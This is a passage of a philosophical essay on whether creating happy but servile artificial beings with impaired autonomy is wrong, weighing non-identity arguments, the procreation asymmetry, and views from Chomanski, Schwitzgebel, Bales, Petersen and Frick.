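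His test seems too demanding. It would also be excessive for a neighbour to lock someone up for ignoring a series of parking fines, but few people conclude that the state may not enforce parking fines. Chomanski considers a milder penalty, banning the professor from advising students, and replies that it too would ultimately rest on force. But so does every regulation, so his argument would count against many laws that most people accept.

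He makes a possible exception for extreme servility, such as a servant that would gladly die to spare its owner a 1% chance of death. Because people will disagree about where to draw the line, he suggests a vaguely worded law that communities could apply differently.

The article does not show that the moral reason is weak, since people can wrong each other seriously without committing a crime. But the comparison with the pill helps the creation objector. Chomanski himself thinks it is worse to override an existing mind than to instil values where there were none.

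### Wronging someone by creating them

K. Lindsey Chambers (2025), in *A Non-Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, uses Kant's moral theory to explain how creating someone can wrong them without harming them. On Chambers's account, a duty to someone arises from the will of the person who has the duty, not from the interests or claims of the person it is owed to, so it can exist before that person does. A woman who sets out to have a child already has the child as her "productive end", the thing she intends to bring about. The child already has a moral identity as the child she plans to create, even though no particular egg and sperm have yet determined which child it will be.

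To will an end is to commit oneself to the necessary means. On this view, creating a person involves more than producing an infant, because a person in Kant's sense can act on their own judgement. The woman must therefore be ready to raise the child to act on its own judgement, or to ensure that someone else does. If she isn't ready, she acts against her own end and wrongs the child, whoever it turns out to be.

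Chambers applies this to a version of Parfit's case of the fourteen-year-old girl in which the mother is slightly older. Suppose that a wealthy relative unexpectedly steps in to care for the child, and would not have done so if the woman had waited. The child may then be better off than a later child would have been. Chambers thinks the woman still wrongs the child, because she decided to create it without considering what she would owe it.

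Chambers's standard could apply to artificial servants, though she does not discuss them. She says that procreators must not act against the goal of creating a being who can act for itself, and the makers of these servants seem to do that. Petersen would disagree, since the servants reason well and act on their own desires. We would need a theory of autonomy to settle this.

Another difference is that the young woman wants a child, so it is inconsistent of her to neglect what a child needs, whereas the makers want a servant and take suitable means to get one. To accuse them of inconsistency, Chambers would have to say that anyone who knowingly creates a person must will everything that being a person involves. She also finds it morally problematic to create a person merely to serve one's own interests, and she could object to the makers on that ground instead. But that objection is close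 to Kavka's extension of Kant, and it does not rely on any inconsistency in the makers' will.

Chambers admits that her account will not satisfy someone who asks in hindsight how things could have gone better for the child. This matters less here, because the creation objection concerns what makers should consider before they create a being.

### Pruss on making a person for any purpose

In a March 2026 blog post, *We should not make human-like AI*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss draws a much broader conclusion from Kant. He argues that we make artifacts to serve our purposes, and that making a person for our purposes, whatever they are, treats that person as a mere means. He thinks this is true even if we make a being so that it can live its own free life, because that is still our purpose for it, and we have no right to impose a purpose on anyone's life.

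But Kant objects to treating people *merely* as means, and a maker who wants a being to live freely is at least partly concerned with the being's own good. This purpose also does not seem to be an imposition, because whatever the being chooses will fulfil it. A being made to wash clothes, by contrast, could defy its makers by refusing. Many parents hope for much the same freedom when they have a child. Pruss is writing about artifacts, so he could reply that parents beget children rather than make them. He would then have to explain why the same hope is acceptable in a parent but wrong in an engineer.

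Pruss's second Kantian argument is that designers of a digital person choose its basic purposes in life and so control it in a way they have no right to. The argument is more plausible when the purpose is service. It resembles the argument about authorship that Musiał took from Habermas.

If Pruss's first argument were sound, though, it would be wrong to make the independent being I for the same reason that it would be wrong to make servant S, even though being I is far more autonomous. So the reason the argument gives us not to create S has nothing to do with S's impaired autonomy.

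### Klara and her makers' society

Eric Schwitzgebel's *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* begins with Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara is an "Artificial Friend", designed to devote herself to a girl named Josie. At the end of the book she stands in a junkyard, contentedly remembering her years of service. Her existence has made nobody unhappy, but Schwitzgebel still calls her creation a beautiful and pleasant atrocity.

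Part of Schwitzgebel's argument concerns Klara herself. She is intelligent enough to understand that she matters as much as Josie, but her makers have left her emotionally unable to value herself accordingly. He thinks recognising one's own worth is good in itself. He argues that we ought to recognise everyone else's worth, and that it would be odd to make an exception of ourselves. He also asks us to imagine a being like Klara coming to appreciate her own worth, with as little else changed as possible, and expects us to agree that this would make the world better.

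Schwitzgebel does not object to service itself. He describes Cam, who has tidied the student cafeteria at Schwitzgebel's university since graduating there in the 1980s. Cam enjoys the work, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. A robot could live like this and have self-respect, but a self-respecting robot would not give up its motorcycle just because someone else wanted it.

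When we imagine Klara gaining self-respect, we compare a being who lacks it with one who has it. That comparison does not tell us whether to create Klara if the alternative is to create nobody. Schwitzgebel's policy is that a being who merits humanlike moral consideration should be able to appreciate its own worth, and he says that makers can also comply by not creating such a being. The policy therefore gives them a conditional reason, whose strength needs a separate argument. For the case in which a happy servant would otherwise not exist, he draws comparisons with parents who plan from the start to do what Ana and Vijay did, and with the people in Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go* who raise children in order to kill them for their organs. Both examples involve killing someone who already exists, so they cannot show how bad it would be to create a servant whom nobody will mistreat.

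Schwitzgebel also argues that anyone who supports creating beings like Klara supports the moral equivalent of a world with a master race and a race of self-abnegating slaves. He thinks we should be sure enough that this is wrong to change any ethical theory that permits it.

Schwitzgebel's claims about self-respect and about society can each apply without the other. If Klara outlived every human, she would still lack self-respect, but she would have no masters. A class of artificial workers could have plenty of self-respect and independence and still live under laws that made them inferior to humans.

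The claim about society also avoids the problem of nonexistence, because the humans who would become masters already exist and can ask whether they want to live in such a society. However, the critic's comparison assumes much of what he needs to prove. A defender of willing servants can repeat Petersen's distinction between slavery and willing service. The critic must then explain why a hierarchy is also bad when those at the bottom never wanted anything else and could not have existed with other desires.

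### Who is disrespected when no one exists

In *The Defective Character Solution to the Non-identity Problem*, Ben Bramble (2021) argues that when acts in non-identity cases are wrong, they are wrong only because they result from or reflect a morally dubious character trait. On this theory, creating the servant could be wrong even if the makers cannot disrespect a being that does not exist yet.

Bramble imagines that Wilma throws away her pills and tries to conceive at once, but happens not to conceive. He thinks she acts just as wrongly as when she has a disabled child, even though there is no child she could have wronged. Similarly, if a power cut stopped the makers a second before the servant began to exist, they would be just as manipulative as if they had succeeded, but they would not have disrespected anyone.

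This doesn't show that makers who succeed wrong nobody. A poisoner whose victim never drinks the tea may be as wicked as one whose victim does, but only the second has killed somebody. Bramble also argues that successful makers wrong nobody, because you cannot wrong someone by creating them in a wronged state, just as you do not tickle someone by creating them in a tickled state. But tickling requires doing something to a body that already exists, while disrespect requires only a certain attitude towards someone, and people can have attitudes towards those who do not exist yet. A man who writes a contemptuous letter to his future grandchildren has insulted them, although they will not know it for decades. If the makers' plan expresses contempt for whoever will carry it out, the servant can be the object of that contempt once it exists.

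Anyone who wants to use Bramble's theory against willing servitude faces a more serious problem. Bramble holds that we have a reason not to do something only if it would be worse for somebody. He thinks Wilma has such a reason because her coldness might spread to other people. If she is so solitary that she influences nobody, he thinks her act may still be wrong, but he doubts that she has any reason to wait. He is sometimes tempted by the view that the act is not wrong at all and only the agent's character is bad. He compares this with Thomas Hill's example of a man who secretly spits on his grandmother's grave, where the act may be harmless but we think badly of the man.

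A creation objector could accept all this. The makers might be unpleasant people and still have no strong reason not to create the servant.

If motives were all that mattered, the makers could also solve the problem by getting someone else to create the servant. They might tell a night porter that the button starts the coffee machine. The porter would not be manipulative, but the makers would clearly still have done something wrong. Chomanski suggests that programmers who carry out other people's plans may not be manipulative themselves but still take part in a manipulative enterprise. That rightly shifts attention to the people who made the plan, but we cannot work out what is wrong with the plan from their motives alone.

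### The same servant made by accident

Suppose a company tries to build an independent mind, but a programming error gives it the same desires as the willing servant. Nobody meant to steer it towards service, so nobody has manipulated it. We might think the company ought to offer the being wider interests, but it would be strange to accuse the engineers of disrespecting it.

A complete accident is a poor test of the creation objection, however, because nobody decided to make a servile being and so nobody had to weigh the reasons against it. Suppose instead that some scientists want to run a climate simulation and learn that it will also produce one happy, servile being. They have no use for a servant and would rather the simulation did not produce one, but preventing it would take a day's work. If they have a reason to do that work, the reason cannot be that letting the simulation produce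 the being would be manipulative, because they are not trying to arrange anyone's choices.

A virtue ethicist could say that running the simulation anyway would be callous. But ignoring a being's servility is callous only if servility is a bad thing to bring about, so the charge depends on there already being a reason not to create a servile being. The creation objector says that this reason is weak or absent. Manipulativeness raises a similar question. Being very ready to shape clay is not a vice, so if being very ready to shape minds is one, something about minds must make it bad to shape them too much. The obvious candidate is their capacity to govern themselves.

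The case would be easier to judge if the scientists could make the being independent, but then the question would be about substitution. Because they cannot, they resemble the couple whose child would only ever want what other people wanted. If that couple has some reason not to conceive, but a weaker one than a company has against designing a servant, then the being's condition is some reason against creating it, and deliberate design makes the act worse.

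A maker might sincerely believe that a life of service is the best life, and give a being a servant's desires for the being's own sake. She does not use the being, so part of the charge of disrespect fails. But she still decides how it will live and makes it almost impossible for it to choose otherwise, so on Chomanski's account she is as manipulative as a maker who wants cheap labour. She seems presumptuous, much like a parent who chooses a child's career at birth. How seriously we take her fault depends on how much we think it matters that the being cannot choose for itself.

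### Parents with mixed motives

People have children because they want company, an heir, a sibling for an older child, or someone to look after them in old age. If it were disrespectful to create a person partly for one's own purposes, most parents would be guilty of it. Kant objects to treating someone merely as a means, so his objection doesn't apply to parents who also value the child for its own sake. But the servant's makers may also want both help around the house and a happy servant, and in Bales's case they let it leave whenever it likes.

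Chomanski describes a couple, the McDonalds, whose motives are less mixed. They conceive their son Ronald only because they want him to help on their farm and eventually inherit it, and they raise him to be obedient. If he chose another career, they would grudgingly let him go. In a second version, they use genetic engineering to make it very likely that he will be obedient and enjoy farm work.

The McDonalds have the same reason for wanting a child in both versions, so if the second seems worse, it must be because of what they do to make sure they get the son they want. The couple who had a child only for an eccentric uncle's money also had a selfish motive, but it is hard to see much wrong with how they brought the child up. So why people want a child seems to matter less than how far they let that purpose determine the child's desires. This standard excuses most parents but counts against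 the makers of a willing servant, however kind they are. But the objection now depends on the servant's independence, and not just on its makers' motives.

### Autonomy, virtue or equality

Chomanski thinks the makers of willing servants would be manipulative even if the servants were fully autonomous. His objection is based on virtue and does not depend on impaired autonomy. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument, refuse to build willing servants, and still hold that impaired autonomy gives no strong reason against creating a being. Schwitzgebel's objection to a society of masters and slaves is based on equality, and it is also compatible with that view.

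Schwitzgebel's claim about self-respect is harder to classify. He distinguishes it from Bales's objection, but Bales thinks that autonomy requires self-respect. If Bales is right, a reason to ensure that a being has self-respect is also a reason based on autonomy. Chambers's duty not to act against the end of creating someone who can act for themselves is more directly based on autonomy. Neither depends on the servant being worse off than it would otherwise have been, so both challenge the boldest form of the creation objection, which holds that impaired autonomy gives no reason at all against creating a being. But we can't tell from either how much impaired autonomy counts when the alternative is to create nobody.

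Bales defines impaired autonomy so that disrespecting someone's agency is one way of impairing their autonomy. The creation objector can accept this definition and ask how much of the reason against creating a willing servant comes from the makers' disrespect and how much from the servant's condition. Suppose two companies set out to make the same willing servant, with the same contempt for whoever it will be. One succeeds, but the other is incompetent and makes someone with wide interests who soon leaves to study astronomy. If what the first company did is worse, it is because someone now has to live the servile life that both companies planned. The objector can admit that it is worse but deny that it is much worse. The companies' contempt can't settle how much worse it is, because it is the same in both cases.

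## What else these reasons would forbid and how much they weigh

The creation objector also argues from other acts of creation, without appealing to nonexistence. People breed animals for human use and have children in places where hardly anyone is free. If some of these acts are innocent, impaired autonomy may also count for little against making a willing servant.

### Labradors and the intelligent retriever

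Humans bred labradors to enjoy retrieving, partly to make hunting easier. Petersen thinks it is fine to have a retriever fetch for us, since it plainly loves fetching, and that it would be worse to prevent it from doing so. Setting such dogs "free" also seems wrong to him, because they rely on people by nature. In his later chapter, he adds that the dog itself wants to fetch, wherever the desire came from, and that satisfying this desire is part of its well-being. Few people think concerns about autonomy give breeders a strong reason to stop breeding such dogs.

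Bales replies that labradors differ from willing servants in two ways. Their desires are not derivative, because they have plenty that do not depend on ours, and even their desire to fetch often outlasts our wish to have anything fetched. They are also much less sophisticated than humans, and he thinks respecting their kind of agency plausibly requires something quite different from respecting ours.

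The point about the labrador's desires is weaker than Bales needs it to be. He also holds that someone's autonomy is impaired if they have their desires because those desires serve their creator's interests, and labradors love fetching because this suited hunters. He can answer that breeders chose only one of the dog's many desires, so any impairment is slight. But he cannot rely on the dog's eagerness to go on fetching after we have lost interest, because the laundry-lover would go on washing in the same way. He therefore has to rely more on the point about sophistication, which does not apply to one of Petersen's cases.

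Petersen imagines making a dog much more intelligent while keeping its desires fixed. The dog would be far more resourceful about fetching, and he thinks it would be anthropomorphising to assume that fetching was now beneath it. A human would find the task unfulfilling, but only because nothing in our nature makes us want to fetch for its own sake. Bales declines to discuss this dog because he finds it more helpful to think about humans, whom we know, than to extend his judgements to hypothetical beings. That preference is reasonable, but the willing servant is also a hypothetical being.

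Whether creating the clever retriever is objectionable depends largely on what else it wants. If it keeps all of a labrador's other desires, it will also want to swim, eat, sleep by the fire and see its friends, and with a mind like ours it would probably develop wider interests from these. It would then be like a person born with a passion for football, and there would be little to object to. If breeders removed everything except the love of fetching, it would be like the laundry-lover, and people would disagree about it for the same reasons. So the example gives us no new evidence that impaired autonomy counts for little. Petersen's remarks also concern whether we may let the dog fetch, which someone could accept while thinking that nobody should have bred it.

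The retriever does raise a puzzle for Bales, though. Suppose breeders start with dogs that care only about fetching and make each generation slightly cleverer without changing what it wants. On his view, the last dogs may have severely impaired autonomy even if the first ones did not, which may seem odd when all that changed is that they became cleverer. But we judge people in much the same way. A mother who decides everything for her son threatens his autonomy when he is thirty but not when he is two. Similarly, a being that can plan a whole life may need more goals of its own than one that cannot.

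### A child in a repressive society

In the human case that Bales prefers, a parent has a child in an extremely repressive society, where the child will have almost no autonomy. It seems implausible that the parent acts wrongly, which may suggest that autonomy cannot give strong reasons against creating anyone. Bales gives three replies to this objection.

The parents need not intend their child to have servile desires. The regime impairs the child's autonomy later, so it is not clear that creating the child does. This fits Bales's suspicion that creating a child who lacks some central good wrongs the child only if the creators are responsible for the lack. But the parents may still have reason to hesitate, because they know what will happen to their child, and people should usually take account of harm they foresee as well as harm they intend.

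Bales also says that in any realistic case the child would still have substantially more autonomy than a mere servant. The police may decide where she works and what she reads, but she can still wish for something else. Suppose a mind like hers needs an autonomy of 40 and she has 25. She falls short by 15, whereas servant S, with its autonomy of 5, falls short by 35. So this answer suggests that there is still a reason against having her, though a weaker one than the reason against creating S. If a regime were so thorough that its citizens grew up wanting only what their leader wants, parents who foresaw this for their child would seem to have a stronger reason not to have her, as Bales's view would lead us to expect if we set aside who is responsible.

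The remaining answer is that raising children gives meaning to many people's lives. Bales thinks this gives humans a broad right to have children, and that there is plausibly no such right to create AI systems. Hereth discusses a similar idea, that each person's strong right to reproductive autonomy implies a general permission to procreate. Hereth calls this perhaps the most significant objection to anti-natalism, the view that having children is generally wrong.

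Such a right explains why the parents may have the child, but there may still be reasons not to. A man has a right to spend his savings on a boat even if he has excellent reasons to keep the money for his old age. If the parents need to appeal to their right, that suggests there is something for it to outweigh. And if a couple under such a regime decided against having children because the children would have so little freedom, we would not think they had misunderstood what matters, as we would if their reason were that the children might be left-handed.

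This helps Bales a little. The couple could not have had a freer child by deciding differently, yet the prospect that their child would be unfree seems to count against having a child. But a child in such a society, unlike the willing servant, would probably also be frightened and frustrated, and that may explain much of our sympathy with the couple's decision.

The right to have children may also not be limited to human children. Petersen suggests that his Person-o-Matic could help couples who cannot have biological children. Someone who used it to make a child to raise would have much the same claim as other parents, even if the child were artificial, but a household that wants someone to do its laundry has no comparable claim.

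### Three forms of autonomy reason

People who agree that autonomy matters may still disagree about what sort of reason it gives us. It could give us:

- a reason to promote autonomy, by bringing it about that there is more of it in the world;
- a reason to respect the autonomy of those who exist, by not coercing or deceiving them and perhaps by helping them to run their own lives;
- a reason to ensure that whoever we create has enough autonomy.

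These have different implications for makers who can create no one, servant S, or the independent being I, whose autonomy is 80.

| Form of reason | Create no one | Create S | Create I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote autonomy | Adds nothing | Slightly better than creating no one | Best |
| Respect the autonomy of those who exist | No verdict | No verdict until S exists | No verdict until I exists |
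| Ensure that whoever we create has enough | Complies | Does not comply | Complies |

Because S adds 5 points of autonomy, a reason to promote autonomy favors creating it, which is a problem for a critic of servitude. Even if the critic counts S's shortfall of 35 as bad, so that creating S is worse than creating no one, creating being I would still be better than creating no one, and creating a thousand beings like it would be even better. Few people who value freedom believe that we ought to have more children to increase the number of free people.

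A reason to respect autonomy does not affect the choice between these options unless the makers can foresee that they will fail to respect whomever they create.

A reason to ensure autonomy counts against creating S but not in favour of creating anyone. If the makers are going to create somebody, it favours creating the being called I. Petersen argued that a ban on adding less than ideal lives to the world would have consequences such as having to prevent the births of animals. A reason to ensure autonomy avoids these consequences, because a dolphin or an ordinary human can have enough autonomy for its kind of mind.

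The creation objection, as stated at the outset, does not address conditional reasons to ensure autonomy. One of its premises is that reasons of autonomy concern how we treat someone, which is true of reasons to respect autonomy. Another is that declining to create the servant gives no one more autonomy, which shows, at most, that we have no reason to decline in order to promote autonomy. But makers can satisfy a conditional reason to ensure autonomy by creating nobody. So the objector has to argue that we have no such reasons, or that they are weak.

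### The procreation asymmetry

It may seem too convenient that autonomy could count against creating S without counting in favour of creating I. But many people already believe something similar about happiness. Jan Narveson discussed the idea in 1967, and in 1981 Jeff McMahan gave it the name "the Asymmetry". Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, formulates it as two claims:

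1. If we can foresee that someone's life would not be worth living, we have a strong moral reason, on that ground alone, not to create them.
2. We have no moral reason to create someone just because their life would be worth living.

A weaker version of the procreation asymmetry says that we have some reason to create happy people, but that it is much weaker than our reason not to create miserable ones. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* uses "person" to mean any individual with significant moral status, so on that reading the asymmetry applies to artificial beings as well as to children.

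Frick quotes John Broome, who spent almost fifteen years arguing against the asymmetry and still felt its pull. Broome points out that the people saved by safer roads will have descendants, whose total well-being will generally be much greater than that of the people saved. Yet we routinely ignore the descendants when we decide how much a safer road is worth.

Explaining why the asymmetry is true is harder. Narveson argued that a miserable child would have a justified complaint against us for creating it, whereas a happy child we never create cannot complain. Timothy Sprigge replied that a happy child would have a reason to be grateful, so we still need to explain why the complaint matters and the gratitude does not. Frick calls this kind of reply the Objection from Symmetry. He also describes an Objection from Benefit: if we have reasons to benefit existing people, for instance by saving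 their lives, we need to explain why we have no reason to benefit people by creating them.

Many attempts to explain the asymmetry also give the wrong answer in non-identity cases. If happiness matters only when it belongs to someone who will exist whatever we do, for example, then we have no reason to create happy people. But a woman who could wait and have a happier child also has no reason to wait, because each possible child's existence depends on her choice. Frick thinks philosophers have mistakenly argued about whose well-being matters instead of how it matters.

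### Frick's conditional reasons

Frick rejects the assumption that we should promote whatever is good. On that assumption, making existing people happier and making additional happy people are just two ways of increasing the amount of happiness. He observes that we don't think about other values like this. Creating people so that they could treat one another justly would be absurd, and our strong reasons to make people free don't require us to create new people so that they can be free.

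Promises are Frick's main model. We have a reason not to make a promise we will be unable to keep, but no reason to make a promise merely because we could keep it. He finds the same pattern in prudence. A climber on Mount Everest needs a working oxygen mask, so not having one is a reason not to climb, but owning one does not by itself give anyone a reason to climb.

Frick expresses our reasons about well-being as a requirement:

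> I have a moral reason to ensure that (if I create someone, they have a life worth living).

Without the brackets, the requirement would be that if someone creates a person, they then have a reason to make that person's life worth living. This reason would arise only once they had created the person, so it could not explain why they should not create a child with an incurable disease that would make its life miserable. With the brackets, they have a reason to avoid the combination of creating someone and failing to give that person a life worth living, and one way to avoid it is to create nobody.

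Frick adapts two rules from Patricia Greenspan to show what follows from such a requirement:

- If it is settled that I will create the person, I have a reason to make their life worth living.
- If it is settled that I could not make their life worth living, I have a reason not to create them.

Neither rule gives anyone a reason to create a happy person. So a single requirement supports both halves of the asymmetry.

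Frick handles non-identity cases with what he calls a contrastive reason, which is a reason to do one thing rather than another. If a woman is going to have a child, she has a reason to have the happier of two possible children, but this doesn't give her a reason to have a child at all.

We can adapt all this to autonomy. A conditional reason to ensure that S has an autonomy of at least 40 has the same form as Frick's requirement. So if the makers have such a reason and nothing could raise S's autonomy that far, the second rule gives them a reason not to build S. If they can build being I, they have no reason of this kind to build it, but they have a contrastive reason to build I rather than S. This agrees with the autonomy version of Parfit's same-number principle. Once they have built S, they have a reason to raise its autonomy to 40 if they can, perhaps by helping it find wider interests.

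Frick's own account, however, does not support the claim that S's makers do anything wrong. His requirement concerns well-being, and S's life is worth living. He believes that people do not wrong their child if its life is worth living and they have given it the best life that particular child could have. His principle about choosing between possible people even favours S over I, since S has a welfare of 60 and I has only 50. So a critic of servitude can borrow the structure of his theory but has to defend a separate standard for autonomy. Frick encourages this, because he thinks that all moral values, including liberty, tend to produce asymmetries like this one.

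### Objections to Frick

Frick recognises that his explanation might seem to assume what it is supposed to prove. He relies on the idea of a standard, such as the requirement that a life be worth living, and the idea is itself asymmetrical. We have reasons to avoid outcomes in which someone fails to meet a standard, but no reason to bring about outcomes in which someone meets it. He therefore gives an independent argument that we have no reason to create people just because they would be happy:

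1. People's happiness matters only because people matter.
2. People matter because of their properties, such as having a good of their own and being able to choose ends.
3. Someone who never exists has no properties.
4. So it is of no moral concern that someone who never exists is not happy.
5. If we had a reason to create happy people, it would be of moral concern when we failed to create one.
6. So we have no such reason.

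Frick gives much the same account in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020). Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find it more plausible than earlier accounts, but they argue that he can explain the asymmetry only by appealing to a second, unexplained asymmetry that in effect restates the first. They also deny that the conditional requirement helps.

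Frick can say that if we create a miserable person, her misery is bad for someone who exists and matters. But if we create a happy person, her happiness is likewise good for someone who exists and matters. We still need to know why expected misery is a reason against creating someone while expected happiness is no reason in favor. Frick's argument shows why nobody should feel sorry for the happy people we never create. It is less clear that we have no reason to create them, because a reason need not depend on there being someone to feel sorry for.

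In a related criticism, Aaron (2022) argues that even if we should benefit people for their own sake, as Frick assumes, it does not follow that we have no reason to create happy people. The blog post *Against Conditional Beneficence* charges that Frick equivocates when he contrasts reasons to bring about good states of affairs with reasons that concern individuals. Caring about someone's happiness for her own sake leaves open whether I have a reason to care about it only if she exists.

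Aaron also argues that the analogies philosophers use to defend the asymmetry fail. Promises and lives do seem to differ, because making and keeping a pointless promise usually does nobody any good, whereas a happy life is good for the person who lives it. The analogy with promises may work better for autonomy if creators owe enough of it to whomever they create, because we have no general reason to take on obligations just so that we can fulfil them. It works less well if autonomy is mainly a good that makes a life go better, as Bales believes.

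These criticisms do limited damage to the case against creating S. They are mostly about whether we have a reason to create happy people, and hardly anyone doubts that we have a reason not to create miserable ones. Someone can also reject Frick's explanation and keep the asymmetry by explaining it another way, as Aaron (2023) does in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*. Even if the asymmetry is false, a critic of servitude could still say that S's low autonomy counts against creating S. But the critic might also have to accept that we have reasons to create independent beings for the sake of their autonomy, and that S's happiness is a reason to create S. We would then have to weigh that happiness against S's lack of autonomy.

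### What "strong but pro tanto" means

Bales describes the reasons not to impair autonomy as strong but pro tanto. If he is right about S, its impaired autonomy should outweigh ordinary conveniences, such as not having to do one's own vacuuming, but a sufficiently important benefit could still outweigh it. He does not say how important that benefit would have to be, and he mostly leaves readers to combine his argument with their own moral views.

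We can get a rough idea of a reason's strength by asking what people ought to give up because of it. In the earlier example, scientists could prevent a climate simulation from producing one happy, servile being by doing a day's work. They don't want to use the being, so we can judge its condition separately from their motives. Someone who thinks they should spend a day on it but not a month believes that the being's impaired autonomy is a reason against creating it, though perhaps not a strong one. Bales's reasons should require much more than a day's work if they are strong because of the servant's condition, but he can accept that the scientists need not do much if the reasons are strong mainly because of what the makers intend.

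The size of the shortfall should also matter. Frick notices that people can keep a promise to different degrees. If a man promises to meet a friend at noon, arriving a minute late may be good enough, arriving an hour late is not, and never turning up is worse still. Similarly, the reason against creating a being with an autonomy of 38 might be very weak even if the reason against creating S, with its autonomy of 5, is strong. This would explain why we think differently about a willing servant and a child who will grow up with rather strict parents.

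### Benefits to the servant

The most obvious benefit of creating S is S's own happiness. Even if the asymmetry is true and this happiness gives the makers no reason to create S, it can presumably still outweigh some reasons against creating S. Every human life contains some suffering, and if happiness could not outweigh that suffering, it would be hard to justify having any child.

Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, avoids this result by distinguishing permitting reasons from requiring reasons like those Bales describes. A permitting reason can only make it acceptable to do something that would otherwise be wrong. Pummer thinks that the suffering in a life gives us a requiring reason not to create it, and that the happiness in it gives us a permitting reason to create it. So people may have a child who will be mostly happy, but they don't have to.

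Suppose that S's impaired autonomy is a requiring reason of strength 50 against creating S, and that S's happiness is a permitting reason of strength 60 in favor. The makers may then create S even if nobody else benefits, but they don't have to. If happiness cannot justify a shortfall in autonomy, they may create S only if there are other benefits with a strength of at least 50. So the two views disagree about whether the reason against creating S is decisive when nobody else benefits, even though they give it the same strength.

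Pummer's claim is about happiness and suffering, and someone could accept it while holding that autonomy has its own minimum and that no amount of happiness can make up for falling below it. An objector who uses S's happiness to justify its servility has to reject that minimum. The objector can still accept that impaired autonomy matters, while holding that a joyful enough life can justify it.

### Benefits to others

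Petersen describes a person we design to have a very strong desire to help find a cure for cancer. If such a being succeeded, it could save millions of lives. That would, on most views, outweigh even a strong reason against creating it, while clean laundry plainly could not.

But a benefit counts in favour of creating a willing servant only if a willing servant is needed to get it. An independent scientist with a passion for medicine might also cure cancer, and would have a life in the evenings too. If the independent scientist would take ten years and the servant nine, the makers can weigh only the year saved against the servant's impaired autonomy, though curing cancer a year sooner could still be very important. A machine with no moral status could do household chores. Bales concludes that, other things being equal, we should ensure that an AI system either lacks moral status or is not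 a willing servant.

This will not always be easy. Bales points out that we do not understand the basis of moral status well, so people who build increasingly sophisticated systems may be unable to tell whether those systems matter morally. He also thinks makers have practical reasons to want systems that pursue only what humans want, since such systems are more useful and less likely to cause harm. Safety is probably the most serious benefit anyone could claim for servility, because preventing a disaster could outweigh a great deal. But a being can be safe without being servile. A person deeply averse to hurting anyone, for example, may be very safe to live with and still have plenty of interests of her own. So makers who appeal to safety would have to show that a being with wider interests would be too dangerous and that they could not do without the servile one.

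The number of servants matters too. If a company makes 10,000 willing servants, and each is a separate being, there are 10,000 shortfalls in autonomy. Some benefits, such as clean houses, grow with the number of servants, so the balance may stay much the same. But if the benefit is a single discovery, each additional servant may contribute very little. Someone could therefore justify creating one servile researcher but not thousands.

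The people who weigh these benefits will often be the people who receive them. Petersen warns that makers who could build such servants would have a powerful incentive to justify doing so, and that clever people once thought they had good reasons for permitting human slavery. He believes that robot servitude is different and permissible, but says that if the controversy persists, we should err on the safe side by a wide margin. Makers who took this advice would not create a willing servant for a modest benefit, even if they thought the creation objection was probably correct.
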